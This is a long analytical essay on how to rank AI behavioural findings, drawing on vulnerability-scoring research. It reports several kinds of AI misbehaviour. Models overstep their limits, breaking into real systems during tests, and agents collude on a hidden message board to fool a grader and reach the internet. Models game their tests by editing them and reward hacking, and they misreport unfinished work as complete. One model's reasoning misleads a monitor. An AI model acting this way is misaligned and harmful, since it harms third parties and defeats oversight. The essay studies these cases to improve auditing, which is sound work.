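If most faults had one cause, an auditor could test for a few that are easy to measure and predict the rest. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) used 904 scenarios to score 24 models on 37 kinds of behaviour, such as honesty under pressure and resistance to manipulation. A single statistical factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation between models. The average correlation between two behaviours was 0.54, so a model that did well on one usually did well on others. Self-preservation was the exception, as it correlated slightly negatively with that factor.

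The general factor is weaker evidence for a common cause than it first appears. More capable models may simply be better at everything, and the factor correlated at 0.72 with a standard index of capability. Developers who work hard on one kind of safety probably work hard on the others too. The statistics may also be unstable because there were more behaviours than models, as Petrova and Burden acknowledge.

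A correlation across models also doesn't show that two faults occur together within one model, and reducing one fault in a particular model may not affect the others. To learn whether F3 and F4 occur in the same runs, the company has to examine runs of its own agent.

Domingues and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, which comes closer to isolating a cause. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 test items, leaving out items on the same subject as the training. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no increase in misbehaviour. Among those trained on bad answers, two models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways. An auditor who finds one bad habit therefore has reason to look for others, but can't reliably predict which ones they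 will find.

### A minor finding as a symptom

A fault that does no harm and enables no other fault can still be evidence of a worse one. Suppose a developer knows from experience that 5% of its training runs produce a model with a general tendency to cheat. Suppose also that 80% of models with that tendency sometimes edit a failing test instead of fixing the code, as do 10% of models without it. If testers see a new model edit a test, the probability that it has the tendency rises from 5% to about 30%. A second symptom that is equally informative, such as reporting unfinished work as complete, raises the probability to about 77%.

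Neither fault makes the other possible, so a ranking by chains would put both at the bottom of the list. The calculation holds only if the second symptom is new evidence. If testers had only found the same edit again in a slightly different program, the probability would hardly have changed. A symptom that is common in healthy models also provides very little evidence. If 60% of healthy models edited tests too, the first observation would raise the probability only from 5% to 6.6%.

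The essay from Redwood Research describes current models, mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, overselling their work, stopping early while claiming to have finished, and cheating on hard tasks without saying so. Its author suspects that these faults reflect a fairly general tendency to seek the appearance of success, but he calls this speculative and thinks much of the behaviour comes from a jumble of motives that worked well in training. If he is right about the general tendency, a misleading progress report is worth investigating even when the task was trivial, because the same model may mislead someone about work that matters.

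A symptom usually warrants more testing, and urgent repair only if the tests find something serious. Developers can also look inside the model. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. To run this check, an outside auditor would need access to the model's internals and would have to know which feature to look for.

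Findings F3 and F4 on the mail agent might both come from a tendency to do more than the task requires. The company could test this by adding an instruction to stay within the task and checking whether both rates fall. F5 and F6 might also be related. If the same jailbreak produces both the insults and the expert attack code, both result from bypassing the same safeguard, and testing for the insults is an easy way to check whether a fix has worked. F5 would then be worth including in the test suite even though it does little harm by itself.

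### Patches and retraining

Engineers can remove a permission to break one link in a chain of software flaws without changing the rest of the system. Retraining a model can change many behaviours at once, which helps if they share a cause. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Only 0.1% of its answers were then misaligned. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code.

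Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to repeat this kind of recovery with bad financial advice and a smaller model. At first, recovery took only 40 good examples, and the model then resisted a second round of bad training. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and a second round of bad training worked. The study covers only one model, but it suggests that some apparent repairs depend on superficial features of the training examples.

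A repair can also hide a fault from the test that found it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on data that was 90% insecure code and 10% good conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 25.0% when they told the model to answer in a template that looked like code. They also trained models on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 good conversations. These models could still pass the standard test but misbehave when the prompt resembled code.

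After a model is retrained, auditors should repeat the tests for every behavioural finding, including those the developer wasn't trying to fix. They should also use prompts that resemble the situation in which each fault first appeared, because a better score on the original questions may only mean that the fault now needs a different trigger.

The conditional rates need new measurements too. If they stayed at 60% and 70% while F2 fell to 0.4%, a thief who sent 1,000 emails would still have an 81% chance of getting the records.

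### Why behaviours might chain less than software flaws

The probability that a whole chain succeeds falls quickly as steps are added. If each step works half the time, five steps succeed together about 3% of the time and ten steps about 0.1% of the time, whereas a chain of ten reliable software exploits would still work almost every time.

Attackers also find it harder to rehearse a chained attack on an agent than on ordinary software. They can install a copy of most commercial software and practise until the whole chain works, but they can't copy a company's agent with its private instructions, tools and data. They have to practise on the real one, and each failure leaves a record and gives the company a chance to block them. A chain that works may stop working when the developer updates the model.

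The experiments on common causes don't fully answer this argument. A model that gives malicious answers to unrelated questions has several faults, but the experiments didn't show that those faults combined to cause a larger harm. The UK institute's results also suggest that faults spread less reliably than the first studies implied.

These are good reasons to doubt a scenario that needs ten separate lapses by a model, but much weaker reasons to doubt the mail agent scenario, whose chain has three steps, or two if the thief asks for the records in the reply.

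### Why they might chain more

An attacker who chains software flaws has to work out every step and make the output of one exploit fit the next. An attacker targeting an agent may only need to state the goal in a hidden instruction, and the agent can find the records and choose a way to send them. The agent can also use its legitimate abilities as steps, so a chain may need only one fault. A more capable agent will probably be better at completing such chains, which would raise the conditional rates unless its developer also makes it better at refusing.

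An agent can also retry within a single run, so a step that works 10% of the time has about a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Outputs that each look harmless can be harmful together, and a tester who grades them one at a time may miss this.

Common causes make double faults more frequent by concentrating faults in the same runs. In the earlier example, difficult mail raised the number of double faults from 10 a day to 50 without changing the rate of either fault. Faults can also coincide across companies, since thousands of agents may run on one model and acquire the same new behaviour on the day of an update.

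This second argument is the stronger one for agents that have broad permissions and work for long periods without supervision. If the harm would be serious and nobody has measured the conditional rates, the cautious choice is to assume that a hijacked agent completes every later step its permissions allow. For the mail agent, that means using 4% per mail until testing supports a lower figure. For a chatbot without tools, which can't act on its bad answers, a minor behavioural fault is more likely to matter as a symptom than as a link in a chain.

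## Did minor faults reported earlier foretell the serious incidents of 2026?

In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Both companies traced the break-ins partly to bad habits they had already seen in milder form. If auditors could have picked out those habits beforehand, minor behavioural findings should rank much higher. The evidence that they could have is fairly good for OpenAI, whose staff saw agents misuse the same software weeks earlier. It is weaker for Anthropic, where the connection became clear mostly in hindsight.

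### Anthropic's four break-ins

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises built by one outside company. In these hacking tests, a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target machine. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and downloaded and altered user records. An internal research model broke into an outside system and stopped once it recognised a real company. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other people's systems after it accidentally made its own task impossible and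 failed to quit.

Anthropic identified two tendencies behind these actions. They were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could do harm. The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Other copies of the model judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems when Anthropic showed them each piece separately, but during the incident the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission.

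Anthropic had described milder forms of both tendencies in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's tests. Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a business exercise, despite having called the practice unethical. Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials on a computer. Anthropic's assessment includes the company's later view that the break-ins were more serious, but not the severity it assigned to either finding at the time.

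The dates make these entries weak predictions. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, before Anthropic released Mythos Preview or Fable 5. Anthropic runs such exercises before release, so the Mythos 5 incident may also have come before the Fable 5 system card. The entries might have prompted the company to search its records sooner, but they couldn't have prevented a break-in that had already happened.

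A better candidate for a missed warning comes from the training of Mythos 5, which had two versions. The first was trained with exercises that rewarded it for giving up when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible. Anthropic left these exercises out of the second version, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

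| Earlier finding | Rating at the time | What made it serious | Method that would have placed it higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing | Not stated in the assessment | A real internet connection that a model could explain away as simulated | Harm at stake, with the finding treated as a symptom to investigate |
| Mythos Preview searched for credentials | Not stated in the assessment | Real credentials and systems within reach | Chains |
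| The second version of Mythos 5 did slightly worse on alignment tests | Within normal variation | A hacking exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real | None, without a larger test |

Ranking chains of findings would have shown the risk in the search for credentials only if someone had checked the network. Nobody had recorded the system's path to the internet as a finding. An analyst who believed the prompt would have left that path out of the attack graph, and the search would have looked harmless.

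### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident began with ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known flaws in software. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents taking the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

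The agents' main goal was to learn how to fool the program that would score their test. They expected the program to check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

OpenAI identified four tendencies in its models: reward hacking, using tools in unintended ways, persistence, and unauthorised communication with other agents. These tendencies combined with one another and with flaws in the test. All the agents could reach the same service for downloading software packages, which had security flaws and let them leave messages for one another. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so each was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a task that had been solved. Agents that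 worked for longer were more likely to start probing their surroundings.

Communication between agents then spread each discovery. As an invented example, suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way onto the internet. If they are isolated, about one agent reaches it on average. If they share what they find, there is a 70% chance that at least one succeeds, and if all the others then follow, the average rises to about 840. METR saw the same pattern. Once agents had found a way into Hugging Face, over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, which an agent working alone would have had no reason to do.

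All four tendencies had appeared before July. OpenAI had studied reward hacking for a decade and regards it as present in every current frontier model. The other warnings came from its own research systems. On 8 May, an agent that couldn't complete a spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. Within a week, agents were leaving one another notes in that service. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access.

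On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service.

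| Earlier finding | Rating at the time | What made it serious | Method that would have placed it higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent tried to get round a blocked connection (8 May) | Not stated in OpenAI's report | Impossible tasks and very long runs | Harm at stake |
| Agents left one another notes on a shared service (from 12 May) | No reason to stop the run (27 June) | More than a thousand agents sharing discoveries | Chains |
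| Agents took control of the service (discovered 5 July) | A security incident, with tests resumed two days later | Further unknown flaws in the same service | Evidence of exploitation |

The last row shows a limit of ranking findings by whether they have been exploited when the list contains only software flaws. OpenAI treated the exploited flaw as urgent, fixed it and told the vendor. But the agents were looking for any route to the internet, so they kept looking after that one was closed. If OpenAI had also listed this behaviour as a finding, the same evidence would have been a reason to keep the tests off until OpenAI had changed the agents' training or removed the shared service.

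Ranking by frequency would have missed part of the problem. OpenAI later reviewed one of the internal model's training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, while the more serious kind, such as passing other agents data they weren't meant to have, had risen sharply.

### How often models overstep

The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, in which Mythos 5 also overstepped its limits, give a rough idea of how common such behaviour is. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is 8% of runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. If the actions had been spread across runs at random, about 18 runs would have contained at least one, rather than 10. A run with one unsanctioned action was more likely than average to contain another, perhaps because one action led to the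 next.

Anthropic has published one figure far below the institute's and another far above it. When it searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests, training and other internal work, it found only the four incidents, which involved seven runs. In most of those transcripts, the model probably had no chance to reach a real system. Anthropic then built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate would probably be lower in a fixed test, because in these exercises an automated auditor was trying to make the model misbehave.

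The three figures measure different things, so they can't be averaged into one rate. An auditor who reported only that Mythos 5 almost never attacks outsiders, or only that it does so four times out of five, would mislead anyone ranking the finding.

### The problem of hindsight

After a serious incident, investigators look for earlier signs of the faults that caused it, and they usually find some. They learn from this how often serious incidents have mild forerunners. But someone ranking findings needs to know how often mild findings lead to serious incidents, and the two rates can be very different.

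Suppose developers record 200 mild behavioural findings in a year, and three of them turn out to be early signs of serious incidents. Treating all 200 as urgent would have given perfect coverage, in the sense FIRST uses to judge EPSS, but an efficiency of only 1.5%, because nearly all the effort would have gone to findings that led to no serious incident.

Anthropic's figures suggest that it would have been hard to tell which findings foretold the serious incidents. An automated classifier flagged mild biased reasoning in about 2% to 4% of training episodes across five models. Late in training, the rate for Mythos 5 was 2.0%, the lowest of the five. In staged tests of more severe bias, several older models, including Opus 4.5, scored worse than Mythos 5. Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary of its test environment in 70% of runs, compared with 59% for Mythos 5. Yet Sonnet 4.6 caused none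 of the four incidents, though it may have had fewer opportunities.

None of these three measures would have singled out Mythos 5 as the most dangerous model. The simulated hacking exercises did, because no other model came close to 82%, but Anthropic designed them after learning what had gone wrong. Before then, it had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits.

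The categories also came late. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it analysed the incidents. Price-fixing in a business game and mistaking the internet for a simulation look like the same fault once it has a name, but someone who read about the first would hardly have predicted the second. Recklessness is an even broader category that could describe almost any incident in which an agent goes too far.

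Experts were surprised as well. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "an absolutely wild incident". That surprise is a reason to distrust any account that makes the outcome look obvious. It doesn't prove that nobody could have foreseen the attack, since the investigator may not have known about the warnings inside OpenAI.

Hindsight is a weaker excuse for OpenAI because on 27 June and 5 July its responders saw agents on the same test misusing the same service. They didn't have to connect a business game with a cyberattack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents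 didn't know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant, even though other staff had seen it. A shared list of findings might therefore have helped more than a better scoring method.

There is also a risk of overcorrecting, because faults move up the list once they have caused an incident. OpenAI, for example, later held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model had trouble staying within scope. That decision may well have been right, but the next serious incident could come from a mild finding that nobody has connected with harm yet.

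### Was the configuration to blame?

Anthropic calls the configuration error the proximate cause of its incidents and believes that none would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. If that is right, the open internet connection should rank first, because closing it would have prevented all four break-ins regardless of how the models tended to behave.

The amount of harm still depended on the model. In the simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Sonnet 5 in 12%. Anthropic is cautious about the exact order of the models, but differences this large suggest that some models would have done much less harm with the same open connection. Anthropic also staged a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its eight production models attacked, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately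 trained to hack rewards did so in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that reward hacking can lead to worse faults, though the test didn't include the OpenAI model that carried out the real attack.

Some apparent faults disappeared when testers changed the setup. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its impossible task, but a bug in the test software prevented it. When Anthropic replayed part of the internal research model's run and gave it a working way to stop, the model stopped every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. In early experiments, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its commercial products could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Neither company had to retrain a model for this. An auditor should therefore try such changes before concluding that a high rate of misbehaviour is a fixed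 trait of the model.

A behavioural fault can also defeat a safeguard meant to compensate for it. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems would have caught the Mythos 5 incident from the transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A team that rated biased reasoning as minor, expecting a monitor to catch the consequences, would have been relying on a monitor that the same reasoning could mislead.

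Both companies should have addressed the system findings first, because those were quicker to fix. The behavioural findings should have been rated higher wherever staff had not confirmed that the barriers around the model worked. Agents at OpenAI had already broken through one of these barriers.

### A record that would give a base rate

To learn how often mild findings lead to serious incidents, developers would have to record the findings before anyone knows the outcome. Each entry would need the date, the model version, the behaviour, the number of runs and the severity rating given at the time. It would also need to list which tools and networks the model could reach, which safeguards were on, and whether the task was possible. Developers would have to keep the original rating even if they later changed their minds. They would also have to include findings that led to no serious incident,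 and models that they had tested for the same fault without finding it.

To learn whether minor faults predict serious incidents, companies would need to search all their models equally carefully. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which the company found in August while gathering records for METR. If a company searches more carefully in models that already have a bad reputation, it will find more incidents there and may wrongly conclude that the early findings predicted them.

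METR has called for part of this record. It wants investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, with which safeguards, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That would make incidents easier to compare, but investigations that start from an incident leave out findings that never led to one. METR's agreed scope at OpenAI excluded the question of whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it could search them for similar behaviour that did no harm.

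Even a complete record would take time to become useful, because serious incidents are rare. Suppose auditors follow 60 model versions, 30 with a certain mild finding and 30 without it. Three versions with the finding later cause a serious incident, compared with one version without it. The incident rate is three times as high in the group with the finding, but if the finding made no difference, chance alone would put at least three of the four incidents in that group about 31% of the time.

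Developers could get answers sooner by also counting near misses, such as when a safeguard blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment, because these are much more common than break-ins. But developers would first have to check that near misses predict serious harm. That isn't certain, since Sonnet 4.6 often tried to cross its boundary in simulation but caused none of the known break-ins.

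## How reliable severity ratings are, and who should assign them

A record of early findings can show whether mild faults lead to serious incidents only if its severity ratings are consistent. If two analysts would rate the same fault differently, a difference between two groups of findings may come from who rated them. Researchers have measured how consistently people rate software flaws, with discouraging results. There is less evidence on ratings of AI findings, and much of it comes from studies in which language models did the rating.

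### How far human raters agree

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who used CVSS in their work. Each rated four real weaknesses with version 3.1, then the current version. The researchers chose these cases and metrics because experienced users had told them they caused arguments.

One case was a flaw in Google Chrome that lets an attacker run code the victim has unknowingly downloaded. About 70% of participants set Attack Vector to Network, which is the official answer, because the code arrives over the internet. The other 30% chose Local, because the code runs on the victim's machine. For a similar flaw in Adobe Acrobat, the official answer was Local, and only about 60% gave it. Agreement, measured by Finn's coefficient (1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for random answers), was 0.33 for Chrome and 0.21 for Acrobat.

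This choice can move a score by a full point. If everyone agrees that the Chrome flaw is easy to exploit, requires no account, needs some action by the victim and causes high losses of all three kinds, it scores 8.8 with Network and 7.8 with Local. Both scores are High, so a team that sorts flaws by band wouldn't notice the disagreement. A team that fixes flaws in order of score might fix many others first if this one is scored 7.8 instead of 8.8.

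Individual participants were also inconsistent over time. When 59 of them rated the same cases again nine months later, 68% gave different severity ratings. If that figure counts everyone who changed at least one of four ratings, and each rating was equally likely to change, independently of the others, about one rating in four changed.

Wunder and colleagues found that errors in CVSS ratings had more to do with the metrics than with the people applying them, so hiring more experienced analysts might not help much. Clearer rules might help, but only if people read them, and 30% of the participants had never read the CVSS documents. A typical rating took about five minutes.

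The study probably overstates the problem in everyday work. The researchers chose difficult cases, and participants rated them alone, whereas about ten people usually take part in a rating. Discussion can correct a misreading of a rule, but it can also hide disagreement if everyone defers to the most senior person. A team can avoid this by having people write down their answers before they talk. Of the participants, 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, and 80% still found it useful. Both views can be right, since a score that is often off by a point can still separate a critical flaw from a trivial one.

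The survey also included two weaknesses that do no damage alone but make other attacks easier. In one, a web server shows which software version it runs, so an attacker knows which known flaws to try. Under the CVSS rules, a weakness that causes no damage has a severity of None, but experts told the researchers that in practice such weaknesses get a very broad range of scores. The participants also rated them inconsistently. The mail agent's F1, which reveals a system prompt, is a weakness of this kind. Such weaknesses can be steps in a chain, so a team that discards low-scoring findings before looking for chains may keep or lose a step depending on who rated it.

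Analysts could also score F2, the hidden instruction, differently. They could disagree about whether the model's randomness counts as an attack requirement, which would move the score from 8.2 to 8.7. A better definition would settle that question. They could also disagree about what an attacker could make the agent do, which could lower the score to 6.3, and only a test would settle that.

### When scoring systems disagree

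Even if everyone applied each system perfectly, the choice of system would still affect the ranking. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) compared four systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months of regular updates. The systems were CVSS, EPSS, CISA's version of SSVC, and the Exploitability Index, a research tool that combines a neural network's analysis of a flaw's description with how often attackers have exploited the same product. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) attributes this index to Microsoft, which publishes a separate index of the same name.

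The four scoring systems agreed very little, including on which flaws were most urgent. According to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, EPSS flagged very few flaws, while the other three put too many in their high-priority categories. A team using one of those three would still have to decide which high-priority flaws to fix first.

Disagreement between scoring systems is less worrying than disagreement between people using the same system, because CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, while EPSS estimates how likely it is to be exploited. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* cites an analysis of roughly 132,000 CVSS scores and 270,000 EPSS records that found no clear relationship between the two. The analysis concluded that the scores complement each other and that nobody should rank flaws by either alone.

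Koscinski and colleagues also tested the systems against later attacks. Fewer than 20% of the flaws that CISA eventually added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities had an EPSS probability above 50% at any point beforehand. The researchers concluded that EPSS rarely predicted exploitation. But 50% is a high cut-off for a forecast that covers only 30 days, and in FIRST's own comparison a cut-off of 10% covered 63% of the targeted flaws. The result is a good reason not to wait for a high EPSS score before acting, but it doesn't show that EPSS ranks flaws badly.

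CVSS tended to give high scores to the flaws that attackers later exploited, but it also gave high scores to so many other flaws that this is weaker evidence in its favour than it seems.

### An early test on attacks against language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether the older systems could rank attacks on language models. They scored 56 attacks, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and ways of stealing a model, with CVSS, SSVC and two other general methods, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. The scores varied little from one attack to another, and the authors concluded that many of the factors in these systems don't suit such attacks, especially factors that allow only a few fixed answers.

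Three language models supplied the scores, and the authors reviewed the models' reasoning. Little variation in the scores could therefore mean that the systems can't distinguish between the attacks, or that the models gave similar answers whatever the attack. Averaging three sets of answers also reduces the variation.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their method on nine software flaws that people had already scored. The models' CVSS answers matched the published ones exactly for seven flaws, but their SSVC answers matched for only one. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original ratings. Such changes could explain why a flaw is no longer under active attack, but they hardly explain why the models disagreed with people three times about how much control the same flaw gives an attacker. The good CVSS result may also partly reflect memorization, because the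 published scores could have been in the models' training data.

OWASP, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have since published schemes designed for AI, which should separate such attacks better. Different people may still get different results from them, and OWASP made a scoring mistake in its own worked example, so errors are possible. A useful test would repeat the survey by Wunder and colleagues with jailbreaks, giving several assessors the same evidence and asking each for a CJS level.

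### Language models as raters

Automated rating is attractive because there are too many findings for people to rate. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that by mid-2024 the US National Vulnerability Database, with a staff of 21, had analysed fewer than 10% of the 12,700 flaws it had received since February.

Jafarikhah and colleagues gave six language models descriptions of more than 31,000 flaws and asked them to choose a value for each of the eight CVSS version 3.1 Base metrics. They left out the flaws' catalogue numbers because models could use them to recall the published values. The table compares the best overall model, GPT-5, with a rule that always gives the most common value.

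| Metric | GPT-5 correct | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 88.0% | 72.7% |
| Attack Complexity | 84.7% | 83.9% |
| Privileges Required | 71.6% | 49.5% |
| Loss of integrity | 78.1% | 37.3% |
| Loss of availability | 68.0% | 39.7% |
| All eight metrics, on average | 79.0% | 57.4% |

GPT-5 did much better on most metrics than a simple rule that always picks the most common answer. On Attack Complexity it did barely better than the rule, even though its accuracy there looks high. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless readers also know how often the most common answer is right.

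An average accuracy of 79% per metric also means that many complete ratings contain at least one error. If GPT-5's mistakes on the eight metrics were independent, it would get all eight right for about 15% of flaws. The true share is probably higher, because mistakes are likely to cluster on badly described flaws.

Using several models helped very little. For 28.7% of the flaws, all six models gave the wrong answer on availability. Training a further program to combine the models' answers raised average accuracy only from 78.6% to 79.5%. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The models may all lack the same information, because descriptions of flaws often omit details, such as whether the attacker needs an account, that a newer model couldn't recover either.

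The study also treats the published scores as correct, but people assigned them, and the survey by Wunder and colleagues suggests that some are wrong. Some of the models' apparent errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous rule.

In behavioural audits, a model often decides whether a test has produced a finding at all. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated red-teaming system in which one model writes the tests, a second takes them and a third judges the results. To check the judging, six other models reviewed 282 cases in which the model Kimi K2.6 had filled all three roles. They agreed with its pass-or-fail verdict in 98.9% of reviews.

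Most tests were passes, which makes agreement easier. Kimi failed 17.5% of the tests when it played all three parts. Two judges who each failed that share of cases at random would agree 71% of the time, so 98.9% agreement is still very high. But all the reviewers were models, and they made their own assessments, then saw the original judgement before commenting on it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may share the same biases, and recommend human checks before anyone relies on the results as an absolute measure of safety.

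In a second test, the judges disagreed more about rare failures. Seven models judged Kimi's answers to the same fixed set of prompts. Two found no failures, and the strictest found them in 5.5% of cases. An auditor who used one of the two lenient judges would have had nothing to report. The choice of judge heavily affects any audit that looks for something as rare as F6, the jailbreak that produces attack code once in 2,000 attempts.

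Timm and colleagues had people check their automated graders, which is a better test than asking other models, but the check covered only whether an attack worked, not its severity. To learn whether a model can rate severity, researchers would have to compare its ratings with those of several human experts and measure how much the experts agree with each other.

### Why adding up ratings can mislead

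CART turns each judgement into a priority. The judge rates severity, blast radius (how widely the damage would spread) and reproducibility from 1 to 5, and states its confidence from 0 to 1. The system then calculates:

risk score = w₁ × severity + w₂ × blast radius + w₃ × reproducibility + w₄ × (5 × confidence)

The four weights add up to 1. With the paper's settings, a score of at least 4.2 is P0, the top priority. P1 starts at 3.2, P2 at 2.0, and anything lower is P3.

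Suppose finding X is that an agent wiped one customer's records, a failure testers can hardly reproduce. It is rated 5 for severity and 1 for both blast radius and reproducibility, with a confidence of 1.0. Finding Y is that an agent often gives many customers slightly wrong prices. It is rated 2 for severity and 4 for both blast radius and reproducibility, with a confidence of 0.9.

| Weights for severity, blast radius, reproducibility and confidence | X | Y |
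|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 3.0 (P2) | 3.625 (P1) |
| 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 (used in the paper) | 3.2 (P1) | 3.4 (P1) |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 4.2 (P0) | 2.65 (P2) |

The evidence is the same in every row, but the order reverses. If the other three weights stay equal to one another, X overtakes Y once the weight on severity passes about 0.38. Zhang and colleagues say the weights should reflect the deployment, and that theirs represent only one possible policy. This is reasonable, but it means a published score is partly a policy choice, and readers can't tell how much of it is unless they know the weights.

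Better weights don't solve a further problem with the scales. A 1-to-5 scale is ordinal, which means it puts things in order without showing how far apart they are. A severity of 5 could be slightly worse than a 4 or ten times worse, but adding the ratings treats every step as equal. If each level is instead twice as bad as the one below, levels 1 to 5 count as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. With the confidence term left as it was, and the same ratings and equal weights, X then scores 5.75 and Y scores 5.625, so X moves ahead of Y.

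Adding confidence to the other ratings also has odd effects. With the paper's weights, a finding rated 5 for severity, blast radius and reproducibility scores 4.0, which makes it P1 even if the judge has no confidence that it exists. Doubt about a serious finding can lower its priority, when it should often lead to more testing. X is exactly on the P1 boundary with these weights, so it would drop to P2 if the judge were 99% sure instead of 100%.

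Risk matrices, which are grids that combine a likelihood band with a severity band, have a similar problem. Suppose a company rates a likelihood from 10% to 50% as Medium, an exposure of 1,000 to 10,000 customer records as Medium, and a larger exposure as High. One finding has a 45% chance of exposing 9,000 records, and another has an 11% chance of exposing 11,000. Both are Medium for likelihood, but the second is High for severity, so the matrix ranks it first. That order is wrong, because the expected loss is 4,050 records from the first finding and only 1,210 from the second.

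The grid is least useful when severe findings are also unlikely, because ranking them means weighing a high band against a low one without the underlying values. AI findings can easily follow this pattern. For example, F5 produces insults in 60% of attempts, while F6 rarely produces harmful output, but that output might be much worse.

A weighted sum can still be useful for quickly sorting a long list. If one finding is at least as bad as another on every rating, no choice of weights or spacing can put it lower. Problems arise with pairs like X and Y, where each finding is worse than the other in some respects. A team can find these by ranking its list under several plausible sets of weights. Findings that stay near the top every time are safe to treat as urgent, and people should look at the ones that move. SSVC avoids the sum because its designers decide in advance what each combination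 of answers should lead to. This still requires judgement, but readers can see and dispute each decision.

### What raters know and what they gain

Some disagreements about severity come from the raters' interests rather than from the rating scales. Four parties could plausibly rate an AI finding, and each knows something the others don't.

| Rater | What it knows best | Reasons to rate low | Reasons to rate high |
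|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | The model, its safeguards and the usage logs | Avoiding bad publicity, delay and legal liability | Justifying tighter safeguards or a larger safety budget |
| An outside auditor or researcher | The technique and how hard it was to find | Keeping a developer as a client | A larger bounty, or credit for an important discovery |
| The company that deploys the model | Its own permissions, data and customers | Keeping the product running | Pressing the developer for a fix |
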